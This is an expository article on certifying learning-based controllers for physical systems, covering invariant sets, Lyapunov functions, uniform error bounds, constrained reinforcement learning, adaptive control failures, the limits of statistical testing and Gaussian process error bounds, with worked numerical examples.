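# Safety guarantees for learning-based control and the role of Gaussian processes

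## What does it mean to certify a controller that learns?

Control engineering is the design of algorithms and devices that make a physical system behave as desired. A thermostat, for example, holds a room near a chosen temperature, and cruise control holds a car near a chosen speed. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot arm or a patient's glucose metabolism. The controller repeatedly measures the plant, computes a command and sends it to an actuator, such as a heater, a motor or an insulin pump, which changes the plant's behavior. Plant and controller form a closed loop because each acts on the other. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, explains that such a loop can keep a system working as intended while its parameters change, but that badly used feedback can cause instability. Whether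 a controller is safe therefore depends on the plant it controls.

The standard notation is short. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the plant as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where k counts time steps. The state x holds the numbers that describe the plant at one moment (for a drone, its position, velocity and tilt). The input u is the controller's command, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that nobody chose. The function f, the dynamics, turns these into the next state. A controller, or policy, is a rule π that picks the command from the state: uₖ = π(xₖ). Safety requirements enter as constraints on states and commands, for instance that a car stays in its lane or that a motor stays below its torque limit.

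### When a controller counts as learning

Data can change a controller in two ways. The designer may use measurements to improve the model of f, typically by adding a learned correction to a formula from physics, and then derive the policy from the improved model. Or the data may shape the policy directly, as in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm tries commands and keeps those that earn a high reward. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) counts both as learning control because both use data from the robot to create or modify the feedback controller.

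Learning-based control overlaps with older methods. Adaptive control, a classical technique, also adjusts a controller while the plant runs, but the engineer must know the form of the equations in advance and leave only some parameters to estimate, such as the mass of a payload. In robust control, the engineer sets a bound on everything unknown and designs one fixed controller that copes with any disturbance within that bound. Modern learning methods can work without a known form for the equations. Schoellig and colleagues point out that control engineers have always used data to model the unknown, and attribute the new difficulty to the scale, expressiveness and opacity of today's learners.

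Learning is offline if it ends before deployment and online if it continues while the controller is in use. A drone learns offline if its makers train its policy in a simulator and then freeze it, and online if it keeps re-estimating the drag of its cargo in flight. Brunke and colleagues draw the line differently, counting as offline any update that a robot receives in a batch between trials. For certification, the date of deployment matters more than whether updates come in batches, because an examiner can inspect a frozen controller once, whereas an online learner may turn into a controller that nobody has inspected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes approvals that rest on a snapshot of the system before deployment for this reason, and proposes tying each safety claim to the assumptions under which its evidence stays valid. A proof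 can in principle avoid this problem by covering every controller that the learning rule might produce, but this requires proving much more.

### Three things called certification

Control theorists and public authorities both speak of certification, and they do not mean the same thing.

A mathematical guarantee is a theorem that the closed loop stays safe if certain stated assumptions hold. Whether they hold for a physical machine is an empirical question. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only derive from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. More data may tighten a guarantee, but some assumption has to connect the data to the situations that the data do not cover.

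A certificate is a mathematical object that lets other people check a controller's guarantee. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes certificates as concise proofs of the safety or stability of a control system. They are useful because they are easier to check than to find. The theory of the best-known kind, the Lyapunov function, is more than a century old, but general numerical methods for constructing certificates emerged only in the decade before the survey. Until then, engineers designed them by hand, relying heavily on intuition and luck. Anyone can test whether a candidate satisfies the required inequalities without knowing how it was found, so even a neural network can propose one. The checker still needs a description of the closed loop, and an error in that description undermines the check.

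In European aviation law, certification officially means regulatory approval, a public authority's decision that a product may be used. EASA's *Article 1* (2018), a page from the EU's aviation safety agency, reproduces the opening articles of Regulation 2018/1139, including the relevant definitions, none of which mentions a theorem. Certification is defined as a form of recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a product, part or person complies with the applicable requirements. A certificate is the document that attests this compliance, and it can be a licence or an authorisation. The regulation separately defines a declaration, in which a company or person confirms compliance under its own sole responsibility, and oversight, the authority's continuing check that compliance persists.

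A safety guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for approval. A proof that a quadrotor will not leave its flight corridor does not give the maker the right to fly it over a crowd, and an authority may approve a machine even if nobody has proved anything about it. Assurance cases are structured safety arguments that support certification in civil aviation, defence and infrastructure. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a software framework for verifying systems with learned components, describes reasoning from tests and manufacturers' specifications as common in these cases.

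### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

Proofs of safety have to deal with the future as well as the present. A car two metres from a wall at motorway speed has not yet hit anything, but no command can now prevent the crash. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point: a state may satisfy every constraint and still lead unavoidably to a violation. What a proof needs is an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. In symbols, S is invariant if

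x₀ ∈ S implies xₖ ∈ S for all k ≥ 0.

When there are disturbances, the state must stay in S for every disturbance that the assumptions allow. The definition covers infinitely many time steps, but checking one step is enough. If every state in S leads to a state in S under every allowed disturbance, then a run that starts in S stays there at every later step. If S also lies within the constraints, any such run is safe.

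A Lyapunov function is a common way to find such sets. It is a function V of the state that behaves like energy: zero at the target state x̄, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory,

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) < 0 whenever xₖ ≠ x̄.

A Lyapunov function V is like the energy of a marble in a bowl. Friction drains the marble's energy until it rests at the bottom, and one can conclude this without computing its path. Similarly, if V decreases as the closed loop runs, then under mild technical conditions the loop is stable, meaning that a state that starts near the target stays near it and eventually converges to it. As Dawson and colleagues explain, the decrease also yields invariant sets, which the state cannot leave once inside. Since V cannot rise, a loop that starts with V(x) ≤ c keeps V(x) ≤ c. A stable plant may still pass through a forbidden region on its way to the target,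 so the engineer has to choose c small enough that the set {x : V(x) ≤ c} avoids that region. Another certificate, the barrier function, does not require convergence and establishes only that a chosen set is invariant.

Learned models are never exact, and the textbook treatment puts their error into the disturbance w. The requirement on V then relaxes to

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) ≤ −α(‖xₖ − x̄‖) + σ(‖wₖ‖)

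where α and σ are increasing functions that start at zero. The first term pulls the state towards the target, the second pushes it away, and far from the target the pull wins. The state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on how large w can get.

### An example with one number

Take a plant with a single state x, say a cart's distance in metres from the middle of a track. A model learned from data predicts that the next state will be x + u. The engineer chooses u = −0.5x, which according to the model halves the distance at every step. The real cart does not quite follow the model, so the true closed loop is

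next state = 0.5x + e

where e is the model's error, which may differ from step to step.

If |e| is at most 0.2, a cart that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 0.4 never leaves it, so the interval is an invariant set. From the edge, the worst possible error takes the cart to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, and from anywhere else in the interval, the cart ends up no further out. A Lyapunov argument gives the same bound. With V(x) = |x|, the change in one step is at most −0.5|x| + |e|, which is negative whenever |x| is larger than 2|e|, and 2|e| is at most 0.4. If the track has walls 0.5 metres either side of the middle, this proves that a cart starting within 0.4 metres of the middle will never hit one.

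If the error is actually 0.3, always in the same direction, a cart that starts in the middle moves to 0.3, then to 0.45, then to 0.525. It leaves the supposedly invariant interval at the second step and hits the wall at the third. Without the wall, it would drift on towards 0.6. The proof is correct, but its guarantee holds only if the error stays within the assumed bound, and this cart's error does not.

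A bound can also fail because it is too loose. Suppose that the true error never exceeds 0.1, but the engineer can only show that it stays below 0.3. The smallest interval the argument can then certify is |x| ≤ 0.6, which extends past the walls, so the proof fails even though the cart is safe. Brunke and colleagues describe the same effect in robust control, where designing for the worst case usually reduces performance. Learning appeals to people who want proofs largely because data from the plant can shrink the bound. But as the bound shrinks, it must remain true at every state the loop might visit, not just on average over the data.

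### How strong is the guarantee?

How does anyone come to know that |e| ≤ 0.2? The answer decides what kind of guarantee the engineer ends up with.

If the bound is certain, perhaps because physics limits the size of the unmodelled forces, the guarantee is deterministic, meaning that no run that meets the assumptions violates a constraint. Brunke and colleagues place this at the top of three levels of safety. At the bottom they put methods that only encourage safety, for example by adding a penalty for violations to the objective that the learner minimises. Such a penalty does not guarantee that any particular run will satisfy the constraints.

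High-probability guarantees lie between the two. The engineer infers the bound from noisy data, and the theorem is that this bound holds with probability of at least, say, 95 percent. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues give an example in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018). They assume that the unknown dynamics satisfy a precise regularity condition, derive intervals that contain the predicted trajectories with high probability, and plan so that the plant stays safe as long as its trajectory remains within them. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and still depends on the theorem's assumptions.

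The probability in a safety guarantee can apply to each step or to the whole run. If a controller satisfies its constraints with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through a hundred steps without a violation only about 37 percent of the time. Guaranteeing the same probability over the whole run is therefore much stronger. Some guarantees also involve two separate numbers. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that "probably approximately correct" guarantees come with a confidence level and a remaining risk that the system violates safety. Roughly, the confidence level reflects the chance that the data were misleading, and the risk is the chance of a violation even if they were not.

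Statistical evidence comes instead from tests. The tester runs the closed loop many times, counts failures and computes how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes such a method for regulating AI, says its main advantage is that it works on systems whose insides nobody can analyse. But the result depends on how the tester draws the samples. A thousand runs of the cart on a day when the error stayed below 0.2 would produce no collisions, but they would not show what happens on days when the error is 0.3.

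Rare failures also require a great deal of testing. The best-known calculation, for self-driving cars, comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. If fatal accidents occur at a rate p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is close to 3. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, engineering.com, reporting RAND's analysis). The RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), puts the general requirement at millions, if not billions, of miles and calls for other ways of testing.

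A December 2025 post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, objects that the calculation assumes the tester knows nothing about the car except its mileage. Developers take abundant precautions, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. This seems right, but as the post concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence developers had beforehand. They therefore still have to justify that earlier confidence, and an analysis of the design is one obvious way to do so.

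Learned controllers have often lacked that analysis. Umlauft (2020), in *Safe Learning Control for Gaussian Process Models*, wrote that safety-critical applications rarely employ data-driven models because nobody can guarantee the success of a controller built on them. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives the same reason for their rarity in autonomous driving, rehabilitation robotics and personalised medicine. Umlauft's remedy was to use a Gaussian process, which has an error that can be bounded and supplies a measure of its own uncertainty with each prediction. This remedy rests on the general claim that certifying a learning controller requires a learner with a theory that people can analyse, because only such a theory yields an error bound that a proof can use. The cart example makes the claim plausible for mathematical guarantees,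 but it is much less obvious that the claim also holds for regulatory approval.

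## Why do most learning methods come without a safety guarantee?

The claim that a controller can be certified only if its learner can be analysed rests on four premises. First, finite data do not determine a function between the data points. Second, a safety proof needs a bound on the model's error at every state the closed loop may reach. Third, a new controller takes the plant to states that are rare or absent in the data. Fourth, prediction errors can grow from one step to the next. Most learning methods face all four difficulties, though a few avoid one or more of them by assuming more about the plant.

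### Gaps between the data points

Suppose the error e of the cart's model depends only on the cart's position x, in metres. An engineer measures the error every 10 centimetres along the track, without noise, and finds exactly zero each time. The function e(x) = 0 fits these data, but so does e(x) = 0.3 sin(10πx), which is zero at every measured position and reaches 0.3 in size halfway between them. The fit would be just as exact with 30 in place of 0.3. Measuring at ten times as many positions would rule out this sine but not one with a suitably higher frequency.

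The engineer can bound e only by assuming something about how it behaves between measurements. A common choice is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's value can change as its input changes. If e changes by at most 2 metres per metre of track, then |e| is at most 0.1 everywhere, because every position is within 5 centimetres of a point where e was measured as zero. The earlier proof needed |e| ≤ 0.2, so it holds. With a Lipschitz constant of 6, the same data give a bound of only 0.3, and the proof fails. The data cannot determine which constant is right, because the steepest slope between two measurements gives only a lower limit on it.

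*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can certify a policy as safe "without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics". Its method assumes a known limit on how far the plant may differ from a prior model. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe for every plant within that limit, since otherwise the learner would have no safe way to begin.

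### Why a low average error is not enough

Researchers usually judge a machine learning model by its average error on test data. Suppose the cart's model is wrong by 0.01 across most of the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, but by 0.35 in the narrow strip from 0.38 to 0.40. The average error over the interval is less than 0.02, a tenth of the error the proof allows. But a cart that starts at 0.39 hits the wall at 0.5 in one step, because the step would take it to 0.195 + 0.35 = 0.545.

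A proof therefore needs a uniform error bound, one that holds at all points of a region at once. The region can be smaller than the whole state space. For the cart, the engineer only needs to bound the error on the interval they hope to prove invariant, because a successful proof also shows that the cart never leaves it.

An engineer must also be able to compute the bound. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* states that widely used bounds contain constants that are very difficult to calculate. This does no harm in a theoretical analysis of how fast a learner improves, but an engineer needs a numerical bound to compare with a physical limit, such as the distance to a wall.

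### New controllers visit new states

Learning theory can often bound a model's average error on fresh samples if those samples come from the same distribution as the training data. This condition tends to fail in control because the controller influences which states the plant visits and which commands it receives.

Suppose a plant's next state is ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and all the data come from runs with the controller u = −0.5x. If the state halves at every step, the data determine only that a − 0.5b = 0.5, however many runs are recorded. The values a = 1 and b = 1 fit perfectly, as do a = 3 and b = 5. An engineer who believes the first pair might switch to u = −x, expecting to reach the target in one step. If the second pair is correct, the new controller multiplies the state by −2 at every step, and the plant oscillates with growing amplitude.

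Control theorists encountered this problem long before deep learning. One lesson in Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* is that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so switching to a controller that the algorithm recommends may make the system unstable. One remedy is to vary the commands while collecting data, but that requires experimenting on a plant that nobody yet knows how to keep safe.

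Statistical guarantees for a learned policy have the same weakness. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that they do not necessarily hold outside the training distribution. One approach it describes, PAC-Bayes control, extends the guarantees to new environments by assuming a limit on how much the training and test distributions differ, but that limit has to be justified.

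### Errors that compound

A planner that looks twenty steps ahead feeds the model its own predictions. Let the one-step error be at most ε, and let the dynamics stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. After N steps the prediction can be wrong by as much as

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴺ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 metres and L = 1.2, this comes to about 1.9 metres after twenty steps. With L = 0.5, it does not exceed 0.02 metres over any horizon.

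Compounding is the least general of the four obstacles. It does little damage if the closed loop draws neighbouring states together, and the invariant-set argument avoids it by checking only one step. It matters most for methods that analyse long trajectories. For example, Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in their proof and remark that, under a weaker assumption, the amount of data required would grow exponentially with the length of a run, at a rate that depends on the Lipschitz constants.

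### Deep regression and model-free reinforcement learning

In standard deep regression, a neural network, which is a flexible function with many adjustable weights, learns to predict the next state from the current state and command. Training tunes the weights to make the average squared error small, but the safety proof requires a bound on the maximum error. Training also favours some functions over others between the data points, but without a stated assumption about the plant. An engineer can compute a Lipschitz constant for the trained network, but this limits only how fast the network's predictions can change. A bound on the error also requires a limit on how fast the true dynamics can change.

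Learned models can also become unreliable when the data distribution changes or when they predict far ahead. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, write that neural networks that predict the motion of road vehicles are often vulnerable to noise and to shifts in the data. They also discuss deep Koopman models, in which a network maps the state to coordinates where the dynamics are linear. The usual way of fitting these models does not guarantee stable predictions. Designers can prevent the predictions from growing without bound by keeping the eigenvalues of the linear part below 1 in magnitude, but the plant itself may still be unstable.

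A larger network can model a plant more accurately and still have a weaker stability guarantee, or none. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that a certain learning controller remains stable as long as the part of the plant missing from its model stays below a threshold. A deeper or wider network may shrink the missing part, but it may also have larger Lipschitz constants, which lower the threshold.

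Model-free reinforcement learning fares worse because it has no plant model whose error could be bounded. Schoellig and colleagues write that it generally needs no knowledge of the dynamics and does not model its estimation errors explicitly, and they list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic". Without a predictive model, it avoids multi-step prediction errors but also has no one-step error to put into a Lyapunov inequality. The data distribution also shifts with every update, since each new policy visits different states.

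Training in a simulator protects the hardware. *SMC-ES* (2026), which presents a method for synthesising verified control policies, describes this as confining the hazards of training to a virtual environment. But a safety guarantee for the real machine must also bound the model error that comes from differences between the simulator and the machine.

### Constraints that hold on average

Researchers in reinforcement learning have their own standard way to express safety, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits the framework to Altman's work of 1999. The designer defines a cost c for unsafe behavior alongside the reward, and the learner seeks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

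E[c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … ] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over all possible runs and d is the safety budget.

The constraint limits the average cost but not the cost of any individual run. If c counts collisions, a policy that collides once in every tenth run has an expected cost of 0.1, and so does a policy that collides ten times in every hundredth run. Brunke and colleagues therefore place expected-cost constraints, along with penalties, at the lowest of their three safety levels.

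That ranking is a little harsh when the budget is small. If c counts collisions, the probability of at least one collision in a run cannot exceed the expected number of collisions. A policy that actually satisfies a budget of d = 0.01 is therefore guaranteed at least a 99 percent chance of completing a whole run without a collision. The bound gives no such guarantee when the budget is 1 or more.

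The greater difficulty is knowing whether a policy stays within the budget at all. The popular Lagrangian methods penalize the cost, increasing the penalty weight while the policy exceeds the budget and reducing it while the policy stays below. *ProSh* (2025) states that such methods can converge toward a safe policy but give no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that learning-based methods are safe in probability, but only at convergence. In either case, the learner may violate its constraints during training, so it cannot be trained on a machine that must not crash.

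Some newer methods do come with a guarantee. *ProSh* adds a shield that restricts risky actions, and its guarantee during training depends only on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future cost. Vignola and colleagues draw many plausible versions of the plant from their model and accept a policy only if it meets a tightened constraint in all of them. For a Gaussian process model under the assumptions described above, they prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of learning. For larger problems they use a collection of neural networks instead and rely on experiments rather than a proof.

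Algorithms described as "safe" solve different problems, so readers have to check which kind of safety a paper addresses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes keeping the average cost below a budget from keeping the state within a safe set at all times. It also distinguishes safety during training from safety after it.

### Which families offer which guarantees

Schoellig and colleagues compare the main families of learning-based control as they stand in 2026. The following table condenses part of their overview.

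| What the method learns | What the designer must supply | How it accounts for error | Typical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression model | Linear structure or a fixed set of basis functions | Bounds on the coefficients | Robust stability; constraints met for certain or with high probability |
| Neural network model | Architecture, sometimes physical structure or Lipschitz limits | Bounds from assumed regularity; sometimes approximate uncertainty estimates | Stability, given Lipschitz or similar bounds |
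| Gaussian process model | Prior mean, kernel and noise model | Probabilistic bounds on the dynamics function | Constraints met with high probability; stability |
| Policy, by model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions | No explicit account | None intrinsic |
| Policy and model, by model-based reinforcement learning | The same, with optional structure in the model | Uncertainty of the learned model | Safety through added certificates or filters, or soft CMDP constraints |
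| Policy, by imitating an expert | Demonstrations or an existing controller | Approximation error of the policy | Constraints met, given robustness margins or a correcting projection |

Like Gaussian processes, linear regression and neural networks can have safety guarantees, and those for linear regression are among the strongest in the table. The families differ more in what the designer supplies. A theorem can use a known structure or a limit on regularity, but when the designer supplies only a reward, safety has to come from an added component.

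An incorrect contribution from the designer is worse than none if nobody notices the error. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, a probabilistic relative of the linear method, becomes overconfident if the designer picks the wrong basis functions. Gaussian processes require less specific knowledge of the equations. According to *SMC-ES*, some algorithms based on them provide rigorous probabilistic guarantees, but these algorithms are computationally intensive and restricted to tuning tasks with few dimensions.

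### Adaptive control, the oldest exception

Adaptive control is absent from the table, although theorists proved the stability of controllers that learn online as early as the 1970s. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let the plant be

dx/dt = ax + u,

where a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, the plant runs away from zero when left alone. The controller keeps an estimate â of a and applies

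u = −(â + k)x, with the update dâ/dt = γx²,

where k and γ are positive numbers of the designer's choice. Substituting the command into the plant gives dx/dt = (a − â − k)x. Now consider the function

V = x²/2 + (a − â)²/(2γ),

which adds the estimation error to the usual energy of the state. Since a is constant, its rate of change is

dV/dt = x · dx/dt − (a − â)(dâ/dt)/γ
= (a − â − k)x² − (a − â)x²
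= −kx².

This update rule is chosen because it makes the terms with the unknown a cancel. V falls at the rate kx², so x and â both stay bounded. V cannot fall below zero, so the total of kx² over all time is finite, and x must converge to zero. The estimate stops changing once x has vanished, so it need not converge to the true a.

This proof establishes stability for an online learner without bounding the model's error, so it is an exception to the second premise. It works because the designer knows the exact form of the plant. A single number describes the dynamics at every state, so the learner doesn't have to estimate them separately between data points.

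Keeping the state within set limits still requires some bound on a, because the proof gives |x| ≤ √(2V(0)), and V(0) contains the initial error a − â. If x starts at 0.1 and a exceeds the first estimate by 2, the bound on |x| is about 2.0 with γ = 1 and about 0.22 with γ = 100. The formula makes faster adaptation, meaning a larger γ, appear to have no drawback.

### The Rohrs counterexample

The update rule can only increase â, because γx² is never negative. If a constant disturbance keeps pushing x away from zero, â grows without limit, and the controller reacts more and more strongly to the state. The ideal plant remains stable however strong the feedback becomes, but strong feedback can destabilize a real machine because its motors, valves and structures respond with a lag that the model leaves out.

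Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how serious this is. Their designer believes that the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u, or 2/(s + 1) in the transfer-function notation of control engineers, where s stands for differentiation. The true plant multiplies this by

229/(s² + 30s + 229),

a well-damped lag that dies out about fifteen times as fast as the rest of the plant. It looks negligible. But while the designer's plant is stable under negative feedback of any gain, a standard stability test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) shows that the true plant becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 17.

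In simulations, adaptation made the control loop unstable. With a constant reference signal and a disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation while one of the controller's parameters drifted until the loop became unstable. A large enough constant disturbance had the same effect even when the controller only had to hold the output at zero. Smaller disturbances only delay the failure, and the delay grows with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A reference signal oscillating at 16.1 radians per second destabilised the loop for a different reason, which was that the lag turned corrective feedback into reinforcing feedback. A similar reference signal at 8 radians per second did not destabilise the loop.

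Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because every physical plant has unmodelled fast dynamics and persistent disturbances. The theorems were correct, but they assumed that plants had neither. The paper caused a long dispute. When a journal published it two years later, as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), the editor added a commentary by Karl Åström and a note about the discussion the paper had prompted. Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms.

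It did not succeed, and engineers went on to test adaptive controllers in flight. Theorists also found fixes, though Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe most of the answers from the 1980s and 1990s as qualitative or local. Their answer uses projection, which keeps the estimates inside limits the designer sets in advance. For plants with a single state, they prove that all signals stay bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. Results tend to be weaker in more general settings. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that with unmodelled dynamics and constraints, guarantees are no longer global, meaning that they do not hold from every starting point.

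To choose the limits for this repair, the designer must know roughly where the parameters lie and how much feedback the unmodelled part will tolerate, which the original proof seemed to make unnecessary. Adaptive control needs a bound on its error unless the plant has exactly the assumed form. Since no physical plant does, the bound is always needed in practice.

### Can testing replace proof?

Testing alone would take too long to show that a controller is reliable enough for the most critical functions. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives one failure in a billion flight hours as an example of what aircraft flight control may require. By the same formula as for fatal accidents per mile, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below that level takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years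 for 10,000 machines running day and night.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach similar figures for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear, and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a tester can rarely afford more than ten copies. They also examine whether a program's record of repaired bugs could predict its eventual reliability. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to find and remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

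Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers and emulators now make very extensive testing feasible. But the test equipment may itself be faulty or fail to recognise every failure. For a learned controller, the simulated plant is also in doubt, because it is another model with an unknown error.

The calculation also has conditions that are easy to break. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that the inputs in the test record must have the same distribution as those in future use. Ladkin describes software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals, but which soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. The likelihood of a malfunction must also stay constant over time, and the response to an input must not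 depend on the program's internal state. An online learner generally violates both of these conditions because it changes its internal state to respond differently, so its failure-free hours come partly from earlier controllers that it has since replaced.

The objection is much stronger for less critical functions, because a function allowed to fail ten times as often needs only a tenth of the test hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by integrity level, and the lowest level for continuous operation requires fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours. By Ladkin's figures, 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to show this at 95 percent confidence. For functions that act only on demand, testers count demands instead of hours. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a thousand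 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, and about 3,000 demands without a failure would support that claim.

Littlewood and Strigini say there is no single limit on what testing can show, and suggest that society could accept weaker requirements for some systems, at least at first. A company with a hundred identical warehouse robots could collect 300,000 hours in about four months of continuous operation. If it freezes the learned controller beforehand and the robots' later work resembles those four months, it can support a modest claim about their failure rate without knowing how the controller learned.

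## How does a Gaussian process turn data into an error bound?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers use it to describe how they expect an unknown function to behave between measurements. In control, the unknown function is usually the error in the physics-based formula. Here, x is the state and command together, and f(x) is the difference between the true next state and the one the formula predicts. For the cart, f is the model error e. A plant with several state variables has one such function for each.

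A GP is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. It is completely specified by a mean function, which gives the expected value at each point, and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. The distribution the engineer chooses before seeing any data is called the prior. Its mean is usually zero because the formula already contains everything the engineer knows how to predict.

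The kernel is where the assumption about smoothness enters. A popular choice, the squared exponential kernel, is in its simplest form

k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2).

The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.01 when they are three units apart. Function values are therefore almost equal at neighbouring points and almost independent at distant ones. Dividing the distance by a length-scale sets how quickly the functions vary. Matérn kernels, another common family, allow rougher functions. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) motivates the idea with temperature sensors in a building, where readings at nearby places are highly correlated although nobody has a formula for the temperature.

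### From prior to posterior

Suppose that n measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ come in, where the εᵢ are independent Gaussian noise with variance λ. Conditioning the prior on these data gives the posterior, which is again a GP. Its mean and variance at any point x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here y is the list of measured values, K is the n × n table of kernel values between the measured points, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured point. The mean μ is the learned model, and the standard deviation σ measures its uncertainty.

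Take the kernel above, a noise variance of 0.01 and two measurements, 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 1. Halfway between them, at x = 0.5, the kernel value to each measured point is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. Because the point is equally far from both, the matrix algebra reduces to

μ(0.5) = 0.882 × (0.2 + 0.4)/(1.01 + 0.607) = 0.33

σ²(0.5) = 1 − 2 × 0.882²/(1.01 + 0.607) = 0.036,

so the standard deviation is 0.19. At x = 0, where there is a measurement, it is 0.10, about the same as the noise. At x = 3 the mean has fallen to 0.06 and the standard deviation has risen to 0.99, nearly the prior values of 0 and 1. The model falls back on the prior where it has no data, which is the behavior that makes GPs attractive for safety.

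However, the formula for σ does not contain y, so the posterior variance depends on where the data lie and on the kernel's assumptions, but not on whether the measured values fit those assumptions. If the second measurement had been 40 instead of 0.4, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 would still be 0.19, even though this prior makes such a value extremely unlikely.

### Why the standard deviation is not a safety bound

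Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* why two standard deviations, which would give an ordinary 95 percent interval, do not work as an error bound. They study a family of algorithms that tune a machine's settings by trial and error while avoiding unsafe ones. These algorithms need valid bounds for the same reason a controller does.

One problem is that the interval is pointwise, whereas a safety proof needs a uniform bound, which holds at all relevant points simultaneously. Under the GP's own assumptions, f(0.5) lies within two standard deviations of the mean with a probability of about 95 percent, but this is the probability for a single point. At twenty unmeasured points far enough apart that their errors are nearly independent, the probability that all twenty intervals hold is only about 39 percent.

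The other problem is that the interval is Bayesian, whereas the plant is fixed. The posterior probability describes a whole population of functions, weighted by how plausible the prior made them. An engineer has one machine with one f. If the prior gave functions like this f very little weight, the interval can miss it nearly every time, however often the engineer repeats the measurements. A guarantee for this machine has to treat f as fixed and only the noise as random. Statisticians call such a guarantee frequentist, and it has the form

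P(|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x in the region) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted failure probability and β, the confidence multiplier, says how many standard deviations are enough. Most research on GP error bounds has been a search for a β that is both valid and small.

### The RKHS norm

Once f is fixed, the prior no longer says anything about it, so the theorem needs some other assumption. The usual one limits the size of f in a space that the kernel itself defines, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps,

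f(x) = a₁k(x, c₁) + a₂k(x, c₂) + …,

with centres cᵢ and weights aᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs of bumps. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and functions that are taller or more jagged have larger norms. The assumption is that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a number B that the engineer knows.

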